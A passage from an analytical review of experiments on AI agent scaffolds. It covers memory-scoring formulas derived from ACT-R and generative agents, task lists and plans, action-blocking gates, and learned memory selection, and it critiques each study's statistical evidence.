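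There are fewer measured results than designs. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) strengthens links between memories that are active together and lets activation spread along them, which is related to ACT-R's associations but not the same. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the system scored 34.74 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 32.19 without spreading activation and 29.87 without the component that reflects on memories. Removing spreading activation lowered the score on questions that require joining several facts by 2.16 points, slightly less than the 2.55-point drop overall, although the paper stresses its effect on those questions. The test conversations, at about 300 turns, were too short to fill the memory, so they are a weak test of forgetting. None of these figures isolates the effect of ACT-R's base-level equation.

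*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a similar system, SYNAPSE, which weakens activation passing through heavily connected memories, much as a large fan does in ACT-R. SYNAPSE reportedly improved recall on questions that involve time or join several facts. The paper proposes a design that, unlike SYNAPSE, lets a retrieved memory supply new cues for further retrieval.

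Other designers have changed what counts as a use of a memory or added a limit on storage. *Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the memories that contributed to a response. If the system identifies those correctly, a note that was in the prompt but didn't contribute is not strengthened. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) cites ACT-R's base-level activation as a precedent and adds explicit budgets for how much an agent may store.

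### Resemblance without a claim of descent

Park and colleagues name ACT-R in their review of earlier work as an influence on ICARUS, an architecture that other researchers had used for game characters. They do not claim to have implemented ACT-R, and they do not derive their retrieval formula from it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* later placed the formula in a framework drawn from the older systems, describing its recency as rule-based, its importance as reasoning-based and its relevance as embedding-based. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compare ten older architectures with 42 newer systems and attribute many of the similarities to independent convergence.

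ACT-R's base level and the generative agents' recency match exactly only when the agent has used each memory once and nothing else differs between the memories, in which case both rank them from newest to oldest. Both systems also broadly take use and context into account, but they differ even in how they store repeated observations. ACT-R merges identical chunks, so three sightings of Giorgio at the piano would become one memory with three uses, while the generative agents' memory stream would keep three entries.

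ACT-R also connects memory to action in a way that the 2023 programs do not. When several rules could apply, ACT-R rates each by multiplying the probability that it will lead to the goal by the value of the goal, then subtracting the expected cost. It learns the probability and cost from experience. A weather agent built this way could learn that looking up the record rainfall takes time and rarely helps finish the report. Fan and Lan found no system in their sample that combined activation, retrieval time and the usefulness of actions as ACT-R does, and they list the combination as something to test.

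## Experiments that add or remove a task list

In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) tested a Python coding agent with and without a task list. The agent works on constraint problems, such as drawing up a basketball schedule that obeys many rules. It translates the rules into code, and a separate program called a solver finds an answer that satisfies them. An optional to-do tool stores the task list, with a status and a priority for each task.

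Szeider ran Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 20 easy and 20 hard problems, three times each with the task-list tool and three times without it. On the easy problems, the tool raised average token use from 15,000 to 44,000 and average time from 18 seconds to 38, while successes rose from 59 of 60 runs to 60. On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 of 60 runs to 45. Szeider suspects that keeping the list distracts the model in some cases, and he now leaves the tool off by default.

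### How much a fall from 52 to 45 proves

The extra cost is well established, since all 20 easy problems and 18 of the 20 hard ones used more tokens with the tool. The fall in successes is much weaker evidence. The 60 hard runs are three runs each of only 20 problems, and 12 of those problems had the same score either way. These are the other eight:

| Hard problem | Successes in three runs, without and with the tool | Thousands of tokens, without and with the tool |
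|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 3, 0 | 752, 181 |
| Crew | 3, 0 | 80, 137 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 3, 0 | 62, 286 |
| Cryptarithmetic | 3, 2 | 43, 297 |
| Mario | 3, 2 | 243, 291 |
| Progressive | 1, 2 | 201, 730 |
| Sports | 0, 1 | 112, 712 |
| Crossfig | 0, 2 | 1,986, 1,592 |

Suppose the tool made no difference. Each of these eight changes would then have been equally likely to go the other way, like the toss of a coin. Eight coins can fall in 256 ways. With changes of these sizes (3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1), the total falls by seven or more in 42 of those ways and rises by seven or more in another 42:

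$$P(|\text{total change}|\ge 7)=\frac{42+42}{256}\approx 0.33$$

A tool with no effect would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in three. Three of the lost successes come from the basketball problem, on which Haiku's score is unstable. Haiku solved it three times without the tool and never with it, but solved it once in three runs in Szeider's separate comparison of several models.

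Without the tool, Haiku already solved 17 of the 20 hard problems every time, so the tool could only lower those scores. On the other three, successes rose from one of nine runs to five of nine with the tool. This increase is weak evidence that the tool helps, because problems with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second try anyway.

Distraction does not explain all the failures. It fits the wolf puzzle, where the agent with the tool used more than four times as many tokens as the agent without it and still failed. On basketball, the agent with the tool used a quarter as many tokens as the agent without it, so it probably stopped too soon.

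### Weaker and stronger models

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, using the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their scaffold includes an instruction to write a plan before acting, a tool for updating the plan, and a copy of the current plan in each later prompt. They compared it with the same scaffold without these three features. Three of the four models were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, from 30 billion to 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified.

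| Model | Issues solved, without and with the plan | Cost per issue attempted, without and with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6%, 25.2% | $0.02, $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6%, 44.0% | $0.25, $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8%, 65.8% | $3.31, $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0%, 68.6% | $4.65, $3.14 |

The plan helped the smallest model solve 58 more issues, the only statistically significant change in success. The two strongest models solved about as many issues with the plan as without it, but cost roughly 30 per cent less to run. On Terminal-Bench, the smallest model again solved more tasks and the two strongest again cost less, though the 550B model's cost fell by only about 4 per cent.

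The run records suggest that a plan can keep a weak model from stopping too early and help a strong one stop sooner. Without the plan, the smallest model's median run lasted five turns, and 69 per cent of its runs ended before it had edited any code. With the plan, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 28 per cent. For the 550B model, the plan cut the median from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model made fewer checks after editing the code.

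Fan and colleagues call the checks that disappeared redundant, but the 550B model solved ten fewer issues with the plan, so a few of the checks may have mattered. One run per issue is too few to tell. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a two-point drop from a success rate near 67 per cent takes almost 9,000 separate runs in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same issues.

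These savings also help explain why Szeider's results on cost were so different. His easy problems took 18 seconds without the tool, so there were few unnecessary checks to remove, and writing and updating a list added a lot of work by comparison.

The smallest model's gain may not come from the list itself. The planning condition also told the model to plan before acting and showed it the plan on every turn. A plain reminder that the job was unfinished might also have kept the model working. The experiment is weak evidence about looping because, in both conditions, the scaffold warned the model after five identical tool calls and ended the run after eight identical failures.

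### What the plan contains

A scaffold's designer can also write the plan. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, has a fixed plan in its prompt: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of this plan. Removing the plan lowered success, and repeating it every five steps raised it. A poor plan lowered success more than having no plan. Adding a sensible step, such as running the project's existing tests before looking for the bug, could also lower success, particularly when the step did not suit the model's usual way of working.

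In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, stronger models solved as many issues without a task list as with one. But the prompt in both conditions included a short workflow, with instructions to explore the files, read before editing, and test the result, so the model without a task list still had much of what SWE-agent's plan contains. These findings seem to conflict with the results above, but the two experiments are compatible if strong models benefit from a general procedure and gain little accuracy from a running record of their progress.

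Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, divided an agent's work into planning, choosing a tool and filling in the tool's settings. They ran 600 simulated business tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles, then gave one role at a time to the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5. Success fell most when Haiku did the planning, by 42 per cent in the paper's table and 48 per cent in its text. "Planning" here means deciding whether to search for a tool, use one or finish, so the experiment did not test written task lists. It still suggests a problem with having models write their own lists, because the models that would gain most from a plan are likely to write the worst ones.

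Written guidance from an outside source helped even the strong model. When Cao and Liu gave Opus a description of the usual workflows in each business area, along with the relevant tools, its success rate rose from about 30 per cent to 55 per cent. A to-do list that the model writes at the start of a job adds no such knowledge.

### Gains from larger packages

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a scaffold with three roles, each filled by a language model. The manager records whether each requirement of the job is completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and chooses the next piece of work. The executor does that piece in a fresh context, without the history of earlier rounds. The auditor then inspects the result but is not allowed to change it. The manager can mark a requirement as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it,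 whatever the executor reported.

WeaveBench is a set of 114 computer jobs that mix clicking in windows with typing commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 59 of them using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus. The new scaffold, which used the same model and ran Claude Code as its executor, passed 92, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

The result still does not isolate the effect of a task list. Ma and colleagues note that scaffolds such as Claude Code already support planning and splitting up tasks, so the baseline agent could already plan. The new scaffold also added fresh contexts and independent checks, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline. The manager accounted for only 2.8 per cent of those tokens and the auditor for 19.4 per cent. The executor alone therefore used about 1.8 times the baseline's total, so some of the gain may come simply from trying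 again.

One example shows how an audit can help. The task was to standardize a document's heading styles using the word processor's own commands. Claude Code edited the underlying file directly and stopped. The headings looked right, but it scored zero. Crossing "standardize headings" off a task list would not have caught this mistake. In the new scaffold, the executor used the proper commands, the auditor confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style, and the score was 0.89.

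OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 longer desktop jobs, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Qwen fully completed nine jobs with the new scaffold, up from three (8.3 per cent, up from 2.8), and its average partial score rose from 21.5 to 35.2. This comparison is less fair because the baseline could only act through the screen, one action at a time, while the new scaffold could also use the command line. The same difference affects the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 12 of a subset of 34 jobs with the new scaffold and seven with the baseline.

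A better test of the stronger model comes from 17 WeaveBench jobs involving games, where both versions used Claude Code. Opus's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 while its token use fell by a third. Qwen's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its token use more than tripled. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model needed fewer rounds of correction. Strong models can evidently still benefit from such a package, though perhaps more from the auditor than from the list. Testing an agent with the auditor but no separate task record would help settle that, but their main results do not include such a test.

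*Harness-of-Harness* (2026) describes a system that puts a coding agent through repeated rounds of work on the same software, and tests the effect of removing parts of the system separately. The experiment used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 45 game-building tasks, with three rounds on each. The full system scored an average of 71.5 out of 100. The average fell to 63.4 when the plan was not updated between rounds, to 65.2 without feedback from the previous round's evidence, and to 63.7 without starting from the previous round's files. Updating the plan therefore helped a fairly strong model, but about as much as each of the other two ways of carrying work forward. Every version kept a plan in some form, so the experiment tests only the value of revising a plan.

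### A staged plan in a simulated household

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, come closer to separating a plan from the checks around it. Their GPT-4o-based agent does chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household where a typical job is to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. For each job, a model writes a blueprint, a short sequence of stages based on earlier successes. Separately, a set of small programs blocks impossible actions, such as putting down something the agent isn't holding. Wen and colleagues tested the agent on 134 jobs with both the blueprint and the programs, with each alone, and with neither.

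| | Without action checks | With action checks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the blueprint | 103 jobs (76.9%) | 121 jobs (90.3%) |
| With the blueprint | 115 jobs (85.8%) | 127 jobs (94.8%) |

The blueprint added 12 successes when the agent had no action checks and six when it had them. The checks added more, 18 without the blueprint and 12 with it. The gains partly overlap, presumably because some jobs succeed with either addition. With the checks, the blueprint also shortened the average run from 20.3 steps to 14.6.

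In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the blueprint produced a larger gain, from 84 per cent success to 92, but over an agent that received whole records of earlier jobs, which seem to have confused it. An agent with no such memory scored 90 per cent. The test had 50 jobs, so the blueprint's advantage over no memory was a single job.

Even the table of four combinations does not isolate the effect of a bare list. Alongside the blueprint, the scaffold had two features that BabyAGI's list lacks: it showed the model examples of past actions that suited the current stage, and it used a separate model call to decide when to move on to the next stage.

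### Showing a list and enforcing it

The action checks in ALFWorld could refuse an action. In the same paper, the success rate was 88 per cent with no rules, 84 per cent with rules written in the prompt, and 94 per cent with rules that ran as code. This raises the question of whether a task list should also be able to overrule the model.

Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, compared four versions of one agent in a robot simulation. The first had no explicit plan, the second made a temporary one, and the third stored its plan for the whole job. The fourth also stored its plan, but the model could use only the next tool in that plan unless it replanned. In the hardest task, the robot had to follow a person, memorize the position of a red shelf and return to it after some unrelated requests.

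On that task, moving from a temporary plan to a stored one added two successes in 20 trials for one model and none for the other three. Enforcing the stored plan raised the success rate from 35 to 55 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, from 50 to 70 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 65 to 70 per cent for Kimi-K2. GPT-4o stayed at 75 per cent. The pattern fits the idea that enforcement helps weaker models more, but each figure comes from only 20 trials. Together, the three models that improved went from 30 successes in 60 trials to 39, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. Mahmud and colleagues describe the results as indicative.

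In tests on a real robot using GPT-OSS-120B, the complete system repeated fewer tool calls than the original software (6 per cent of all calls, compared with 19) and succeeded in more trials (30 of 40, compared with 23). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of storing a plan from the effect of enforcing it.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested the same question with far more runs. In its simulated purchasing projects, a user requests steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must carry out each step once, unless the user tells it to redo one, and refuse steps that are blocked or cancelled. One mistake fails the whole project. The table gives the share of ten-step projects without a mistake, with 128 projects for each figure. In the middle column, the model reasoned at length before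 each reply.

| What the scaffold does with the record of progress | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Shows an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Gives an instruction based on the record | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Also blocks actions that break the rules | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist in this test was always correct, yet models often acted against it. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. In its reply, the model acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, then booked it again. An instruction worked better, probably because the model no longer had to work out what the checklist implied for the current request.

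Qwen3-235B did better with a record it kept itself, at 70 per cent, than with the accurate checklist, even though nobody verified the record's entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences a model more than reading it does. If so, that is a reason to use to-do tools that the model updates, but the agent in this test still repeated finished steps 21 times in 128 projects.

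The blocking figures in the bottom row measure how well the gate's record matched the project. They show very little about the model, because a program with no memory that tried to carry out every request would score 99 per cent behind the same gate. When another model reworded the user's requests, the gate sometimes matched them to the wrong step, and success in that test fell from 100 per cent to 78 per cent.

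Blocking an agent's actions did harm when the right time to act depended on judgement. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to notice a cue in ordinary text and then act on an earlier intention, Qwen3.6-35B scored 63 per cent with the conversation alone and 72 per cent with a checklist. It scored 55 per cent with a gate that used another model call to determine which actions were due, because the gate blocked many correct actions. For the radio station in Leeds, a gate could safely stop the agent from sending its report before it has checked for wind warnings, but would be unreliable for deciding whether the forecast justifies an extra check.

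A gate also helps only when the model makes mistakes that the gate can prevent. In a test based on an airline's booking rules, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted actions that broke the rules.

### The length of the job

Builders usually argue that agents need task lists for long work, and some evidence supports them. Ma and colleagues found their largest WeaveBench gains in design and three-dimensional work, at 60 and 50 percentage points, while several short analytical categories of Terminal-Bench improved little or got worse. They attribute the larger gains to the agent's need to keep track of many interdependent results in those jobs. Their scaffold helped little when the obstacle was a single hard step, since checking a wrong answer does not enable the model to find a right one.

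Szeider's results on hard problems weakly suggest the same thing. When he added the to-do tool, the five problems that had used the most tokens without it had one fewer success in total, while the other fifteen had six fewer. But those five include crossfig, which the tool helped most, and basketball, which it apparently hurt badly.

Zhang and colleagues gave every purchasing project a 44-turn conversation and the same number of traps, such as a new request for finished work, however many steps the project had. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed between 34 and 50 per cent of projects without a mistake across sizes from five to 18 steps, and it did better on a set of 15-step projects than on the ten-step ones. How many chances an agent has to repeat or skip something probably matters more than how many items are on its list.

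## Experiments on memory scoring

The first evidence for the generative agents' memory came from interviews that Park and colleagues held with the characters of Smallville, the simulated town, after two days of game time. They asked questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" and "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" The language model answered each question four times, once with the character's whole memory and three times with parts of it withheld. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life wrote a fifth answer. One hundred evaluators then ranked the five answers by believability for one question from each of five categories.

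TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rate players, turned the rankings into ratings.

| What the answer could draw on | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowdworker's own judgement | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two rows. At TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings mean that an answer from the full system would beat one with no memory about 93 per cent of the time, and one without reflections about 69 per cent of the time. The paper also describes the gap between top and bottom as eight standard deviations. This makes the gap sound larger than it is, because the standard deviations measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more evaluators take part, however much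 the answers vary.

No condition removed importance, recency or relevance on its own. The rise from 21.21 to 25.64 shows that characters were more believable with observations than without them, but a search by relevance alone might have raised the score as much. Importance could also have helped indirectly, because importance scores trigger the characters' reflections. Testing this would require a version in which characters reflect at fixed times. The interviews also could not show how scoring affects a character's behaviour, because Park and colleagues withheld memories only at the interview, after every character had lived through both days with the full system.

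### What the characters failed to retrieve

Some of the interviews showed retrieval failures. When asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, a character called Tom was not sure there was one, but remembered that he had to discuss the mayoral election with her at the party, "if one is happening". The scaffold had retrieved his plan for the conversation but not the memory of hearing about the party. Another character, Rajiv, had heard that Sam was standing in the election, but said he hadn't been following it closely.

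Isabella invited 12 characters to her party, and five came. Three of the other seven said they had conflicting commitments. The remaining four said they were interested but made no plan to attend.

The ranking formula may not explain those four. An interview question about the party makes the invitation highly relevant. The prompt that plans a character's day contains summaries of the character and the previous day, with no question about invitations, so the invitation could reach the plan only if a summary included it. A high importance score can raise a memory's rank in a search, but it doesn't make the scaffold search for that memory. Park and colleagues do not give the scores of the memories involved, so the model may also have rated the invitations too low, or read them and planned something else.

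Characters made up acquaintances in only six of 453 answers about whom they knew. Omissions are harder to find, and Park and colleagues could identify them only because they had a complete record of what each character had heard. They also found that choosing the right memories became harder as the streams grew, and left tuning the three components to future work.

### A coding test that could not find a difference

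*Measure Before You Manage* tested an adapted version of the formula on an agent repairing bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It compared six ways of managing the agent's working memory. One kept everything, and the other five had to stay within a limit set for each task. Of those five, one ranked items by the adapted score, one favoured the newest items, one favoured the most recently used items, and two compressed items in different ways.

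The researchers planned 24 tasks, but only eight ran to completion under all six arrangements, with one run per task in each arrangement. They counted repeated tool calls, meaning calls that used the same tool and settings as an earlier one. In the table, a negative difference means the adapted score led to fewer repeated calls.

| Compared with | Mean difference in repeated calls | Tasks with any difference | p-value | Smallest p-value possible |
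|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest items first | −0.375 | 5 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| Most recently used first | −0.125 | 7 of 8 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| Uniform compression | +0.125 | 6 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Compression by type of item | +0.5 | 6 of 8 | 0.22 | 0.031 |

None of these differences survived correction for making four comparisons, and none could have. The statistical test ignores tasks on which two arrangements tie. If *m* tasks remain, their differences can point up or down in $2^m$ ways, so even if all of them favour the same arrangement, the two-sided p-value is

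$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^m}.$$

With seven tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. The correction multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, giving 0.063, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if the adapted score had won on every task without a tie, the paper would have reported no significant difference. The result is therefore not evidence that scoring is useless.

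The experiment also does not test the score by itself. The compression setups differed from the scoring setup in how they stored items and whether they could retrieve old ones. The two simpler rankings are fairer comparisons because they used the same packing method as the adapted score, but the adapted score added importance and relevance together. Setting only the importance weight to zero would have isolated the effect of importance. The agents also received different amounts to read despite the common limit. On one task, the typical amounts under the adapted score and newest-first differed by 18.7 per cent.

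The experiment has no valid measure of whether the agent fixed the bugs. Repeated calls are a poor substitute, because an agent has good reason to rerun a test after editing the code.

The evidence is firmer that rating importance adds model calls and running time. The ratings took 285 extra language-model calls, more than the 198 the agent used for the tasks themselves. All eight tasks took longer than with newest-first, by 67 seconds on average, though some of the added time came from the agent taking different steps.

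### Weights chosen by hand

*Measure Before You Manage* includes its weights in the definition of its adaptation and does not compare them with other values. *AURA*, the agent design that looks for unstated needs, uses another set of weights. In *MEMOIR*, Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) use a third set in a memory they built for agents that hold long conversations. Their formula multiplies a memory's similarity to the question by a factor that grows with the memory's importance.

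| System | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Origin of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | Set by hand |
| *Measure Before You Manage* | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Set by hand |
| *AURA* | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Set by hand |
| *MEMOIR* | 0 | 1 | 0.1, in addition to similarity itself | Tuned by experiment |

These sets of weights differ in how much they favor importance over recency and similarity. The generative agents' formula weights importance and recency equally, *Measure Before You Manage* gives importance four times the weight of recency, and MEMOIR does not use recency. AURA gives importance a third more weight than similarity, while *Measure Before You Manage* gives it a third less.

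MEMOIR's multiplication also limits the effect of importance. In an additive formula, a memory with a high importance score can reach the prompt even when it has little to do with the question. In MEMOIR, importance can at most roughly double the similarity term, and it adds nothing to the least similar memory, whose scaled similarity is zero. This would keep a memory of a break-up out of a conversation about pastries, but it would also make it harder for the Leeds weather agent to retrieve its warning about stale figures if the question didn't resemble the warning.

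Tuning a weight on data justifies it better than intuition does, but only for that data. Anand and colleagues tuned another part of their formula, which rewards exact word matches, on LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations. They switched that part off for a second benchmark, LongMemEval. The system then found 86.6 per cent of the relevant context, compared with 86.4 per cent for similarity alone.

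*Measure Before You Manage* found a similar pattern in one of its compression methods, which scores items partly by hand-set weights for each type. On the 15 tasks used to develop it, the method averaged 1.6 fewer repeated calls than a simple rule that dropped the oldest items first. On eight new tasks, the advantage was 0.5, with no difference on six of them. Eight tasks are too few to show that the advantage disappeared, but the first result no longer counts as support for the weights.

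### Learned weights

If no single set of weights suits every job, a program could learn them. In *Learn to Memorize*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to choose the weights for each pairing of a situation and a memory. Their agents had up to five steps to search and answer each question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Three models each attempted 329 questions with each type of memory, for a total of 987 attempts per type.

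Their baselines include a comparison missing from the Smallville study, between retrieving memories by relevance alone and using the generative agents' method, with weighted scoring and reflection. Relevance alone led to 221 correct answers and the generative agents' method to 198. Relevance alone did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and difficulty and tied in one. On MemDaily, a test of questions about a user's earlier messages, the two methods had the same accuracy.

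This is the most direct evidence so far that recency and importance may add little to relevance in question answering, but it has two weaknesses. The generative agents' method also wrote reflections, which may have taken up room or misled the models. And a run of at most five steps leaves few memories to choose from, so HotpotQA hardly tests importance scores in their intended use, which is selecting a few memories from thousands.

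The learned weights made little difference either. The untrained version of the new system already produced 317 correct answers, far more than either baseline, so most of its advantage must have come from elsewhere. Two likely sources are condensing observations before storing them and merging retrieved memories into a single text. Training only the retrieval weights raised the total to 328, a gain of about one percentage point that could easily be chance. Llama-3.1 did worse with the trained weights at two of the three difficulty levels.

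Training storage, retrieval and merging separately on old runs and then combining them lowered the total to 276. Training them together on fresh runs raised it to 351. Zhang and colleagues explain that each separately trained part had adapted to untrained versions of the others. A designer who tunes retrieval weights and later changes how the agent writes its notes may therefore need to retune the weights.

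### How well models rate importance

Weights matter less if the importance ratings are unreliable. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested ratings from four language models. They paired a query with a sentence containing very little information, then added information step by step, counting each fuller version as more important. Each model rated the sentences from 0 to 1, and the table shows how well the models' rankings matched the intended order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ratings scored 0.498.

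| Model | Instructions only | Instructions with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.814 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.774 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.629 | 0.439 |

All four models beat random ratings when they had only instructions, so the ratings contain some information. They also depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o ranked the sentences much less accurately than the smaller version of the model. Adding examples to the prompt, normally a safe way to clarify a task, reduced Qwen-2.5's lead over random ratings by about 70 per cent. Llama-3.1 did worse than random with examples, largely because it failed to return a usable score 66 per cent of the time. A scaffold that stores such ratings permanently will also store the effects of the model and prompt that produced them, and if its owner changes models halfway through, the scores of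 old and new memories won't be comparable.

A small scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained for this task reached 0.978. A high score was likely because its training examples were built the same way as the test examples. The scorer also has a more general advantage over a rating fixed when a memory is stored, because it compares each memory with the current situation.

These results don't show whether highly rated memories turn out to be useful. The test made a sentence more important by adding information to it. "Rain from noon, with gusts of 50 miles an hour" would correctly outrank "Rain tomorrow". But the Leeds agent's note that the forecast service returns old figures before five might not outrank a long, detailed note about last week's weather.

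The test also had no repeat ratings, so it does not show whether a model would give the same memory the same score twice. *Measure Before You Manage* doesn't show this either, because it saved each rating and reused it for the rest of the run. A researcher could settle both questions with a fairly small experiment that has a model rate a few hundred notes several times each, then runs the agent with and without each note to see whether the ratings predicted which ones mattered.

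### Importance earned through use

MEMOIR avoids the prediction problem by waiting. It has no model-given rating. After each answer, the scaffold estimates how far each retrieved memory contributed and raises its importance *w* accordingly:

$$w \leftarrow \min(1,\; w + 0.3\,\tau\,d)$$

Here τ is the share of the memory's words that also appear in the answer, and *d* is a discount for memories lower in the ranking. A memory with half its words in the answer gains at most 0.15. This is stricter than the generative agents' rule, which refreshes every memory that enters a prompt.

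Even so, rewarding use can lock in early choices, since a memory must be retrieved before it can earn anything. Anand and colleagues therefore add a bonus for neglected memories. After *t* questions, a memory that the scaffold has retrieved *n* times gets

$$\text{bonus}=0.05\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+t)}{1+n}}.$$

After 99 questions, the bonus is 0.107 for a memory never retrieved and 0.036 for one retrieved eight times. This is enough to decide between memories with close scores, but too little to promote an irrelevant one.

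The method was tested on 1,905 LoCoMo questions about ten long conversations. Performance was measured as the share of necessary memories that appeared among the first five retrieved. This share was 58.82 per cent when memories received no credit for being used.

| Version | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for use | +0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Credit and the bonus for neglected memories | +1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
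| The same, with credit only after confident answers | +1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Credit and bonus, using the correct answers | +1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

Credit for use may have no effect without the bonus. None of these versions has the bonus alone, so its effect without the credit is less clear. Anand and colleagues also did not directly test the difference between the first two rows. The gains were concentrated in questions that require joining several facts, where the third version improved retrieval by 7.17 points. The complete system beat plain similarity by 11.92 points overall, but roughly ten of those points came from parts unrelated to credit, such as matching exact words.

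The comparison also does not include a version in which a language model rates importance. It shows that importance gained through use can help a little, but not whether it helps more than a rating given in advance.

Anand and colleagues report a modest correlation, about 0.39, between earned importance and a memory's actual value as evidence, which means that importance accounted for some 15 per cent of the variation. The conditions were favourable, because the credit in that test came from the correct answers, which a working agent would not have. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring whether an importance score predicts usefulness.

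Making importance fade with age lowered retrieval scores by 0.28 points overall but by 5.92 on questions that join several facts, presumably because a fact from an early conversation can go unused until a much later question needs it. The paper gives the same reason for never lowering a memory's importance. LoCoMo is a favorable test for this argument because its questions range over whole conversations. Recency is much more useful for an agent that writes weather reports, because yesterday's forecast is usually misleading today.

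*CAMeR* combines credit with forgetting. Each round, it multiplies every memory's weight by 0.99 and adds 0.2 to any memory whose match score with the question exceeds 0.25. The score is weighted 60 per cent on similarity of meaning and 40 per cent on keyword overlap, which is meant to exclude memories that merely sound related.

In the paper's longer test, which ran for 100 rounds, the gap in weight between activated and never-activated memories was only 0.039, compared with 0.024 with similarity alone. Ranking memories by both weight and similarity improved retrieval precision by only 0.008 over similarity alone.

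The chosen constants partly explain the small gap. If a question activates a memory with probability *p* each round, the expected gain is 0.2*p* and the expected loss is 0.01*w*. The two are equal at $w=20p$, so any memory activated more than about once in 20 rounds drifts towards the maximum weight of 1. The system then cannot distinguish a memory the agent needs occasionally from one it needs constantly. Learning the decay rates instead gave worse results and drove the weights far too low. The paper attributes this to having only about 280 training examples.

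The paper's main example also contradicts its rule. For a question about Python libraries, the paper lists a note about a pet python named Monty as correctly suppressed. The note's match score is 0.31, above the threshold of 0.25, so the rule as written would strengthen it. The error may be in the example rather than the code, but the benchmark is weak evidence that the method works, because its questions and memories are synthetic and it does not test whether an agent completes any task.

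### Selection trained on results

In *MemSifter* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a small language model replaces the separate scores. It reads the current task and the agent's history, reasons about what would help, and lists the ten most useful past sessions. A larger model then does the task with those sessions in its prompt.

The small model learns from how well the larger one performs. During training, the larger model attempts each task with no memories, then with the top one, two, three, five and so on. If $s_k$ is its score with the first *k* sessions, the reward is

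$$R=\sum_{n}\frac{s_{k_n}-s_{k_{n-1}}}{\log_2(k_n+1)},\qquad k_0=0.$$

Suppose the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the larger model fails without memory and succeeds once it has the top session, the reward is 1. If it needs the top two sessions, the reward is 0.63, and if it needs the top five, 0.39. If it is already right without memory and stays right, the reward is 0, however relevant the sessions look. If adding the top session changes its right answer to a wrong one and later sessions don't correct it, the reward is −1.

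This is closer than poignancy or earned credit to what a designer would want importance to mean, because it measures the difference a memory makes. The warning about stale figures would receive the full reward on any morning when the report would have failed without it.

Tan and colleagues compared their system with others on eight benchmarks. On LoCoMo, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the larger model, their system's answers scored 41.8 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 29.5 when the scaffold selected sessions by similarity of meaning. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On the longest version of LongMemEval, with histories of about a million tokens, the scores were 33.3 and 29.9. None of the competing systems used the generative agents' formula, so the results do not show how much outcome training improves on it.

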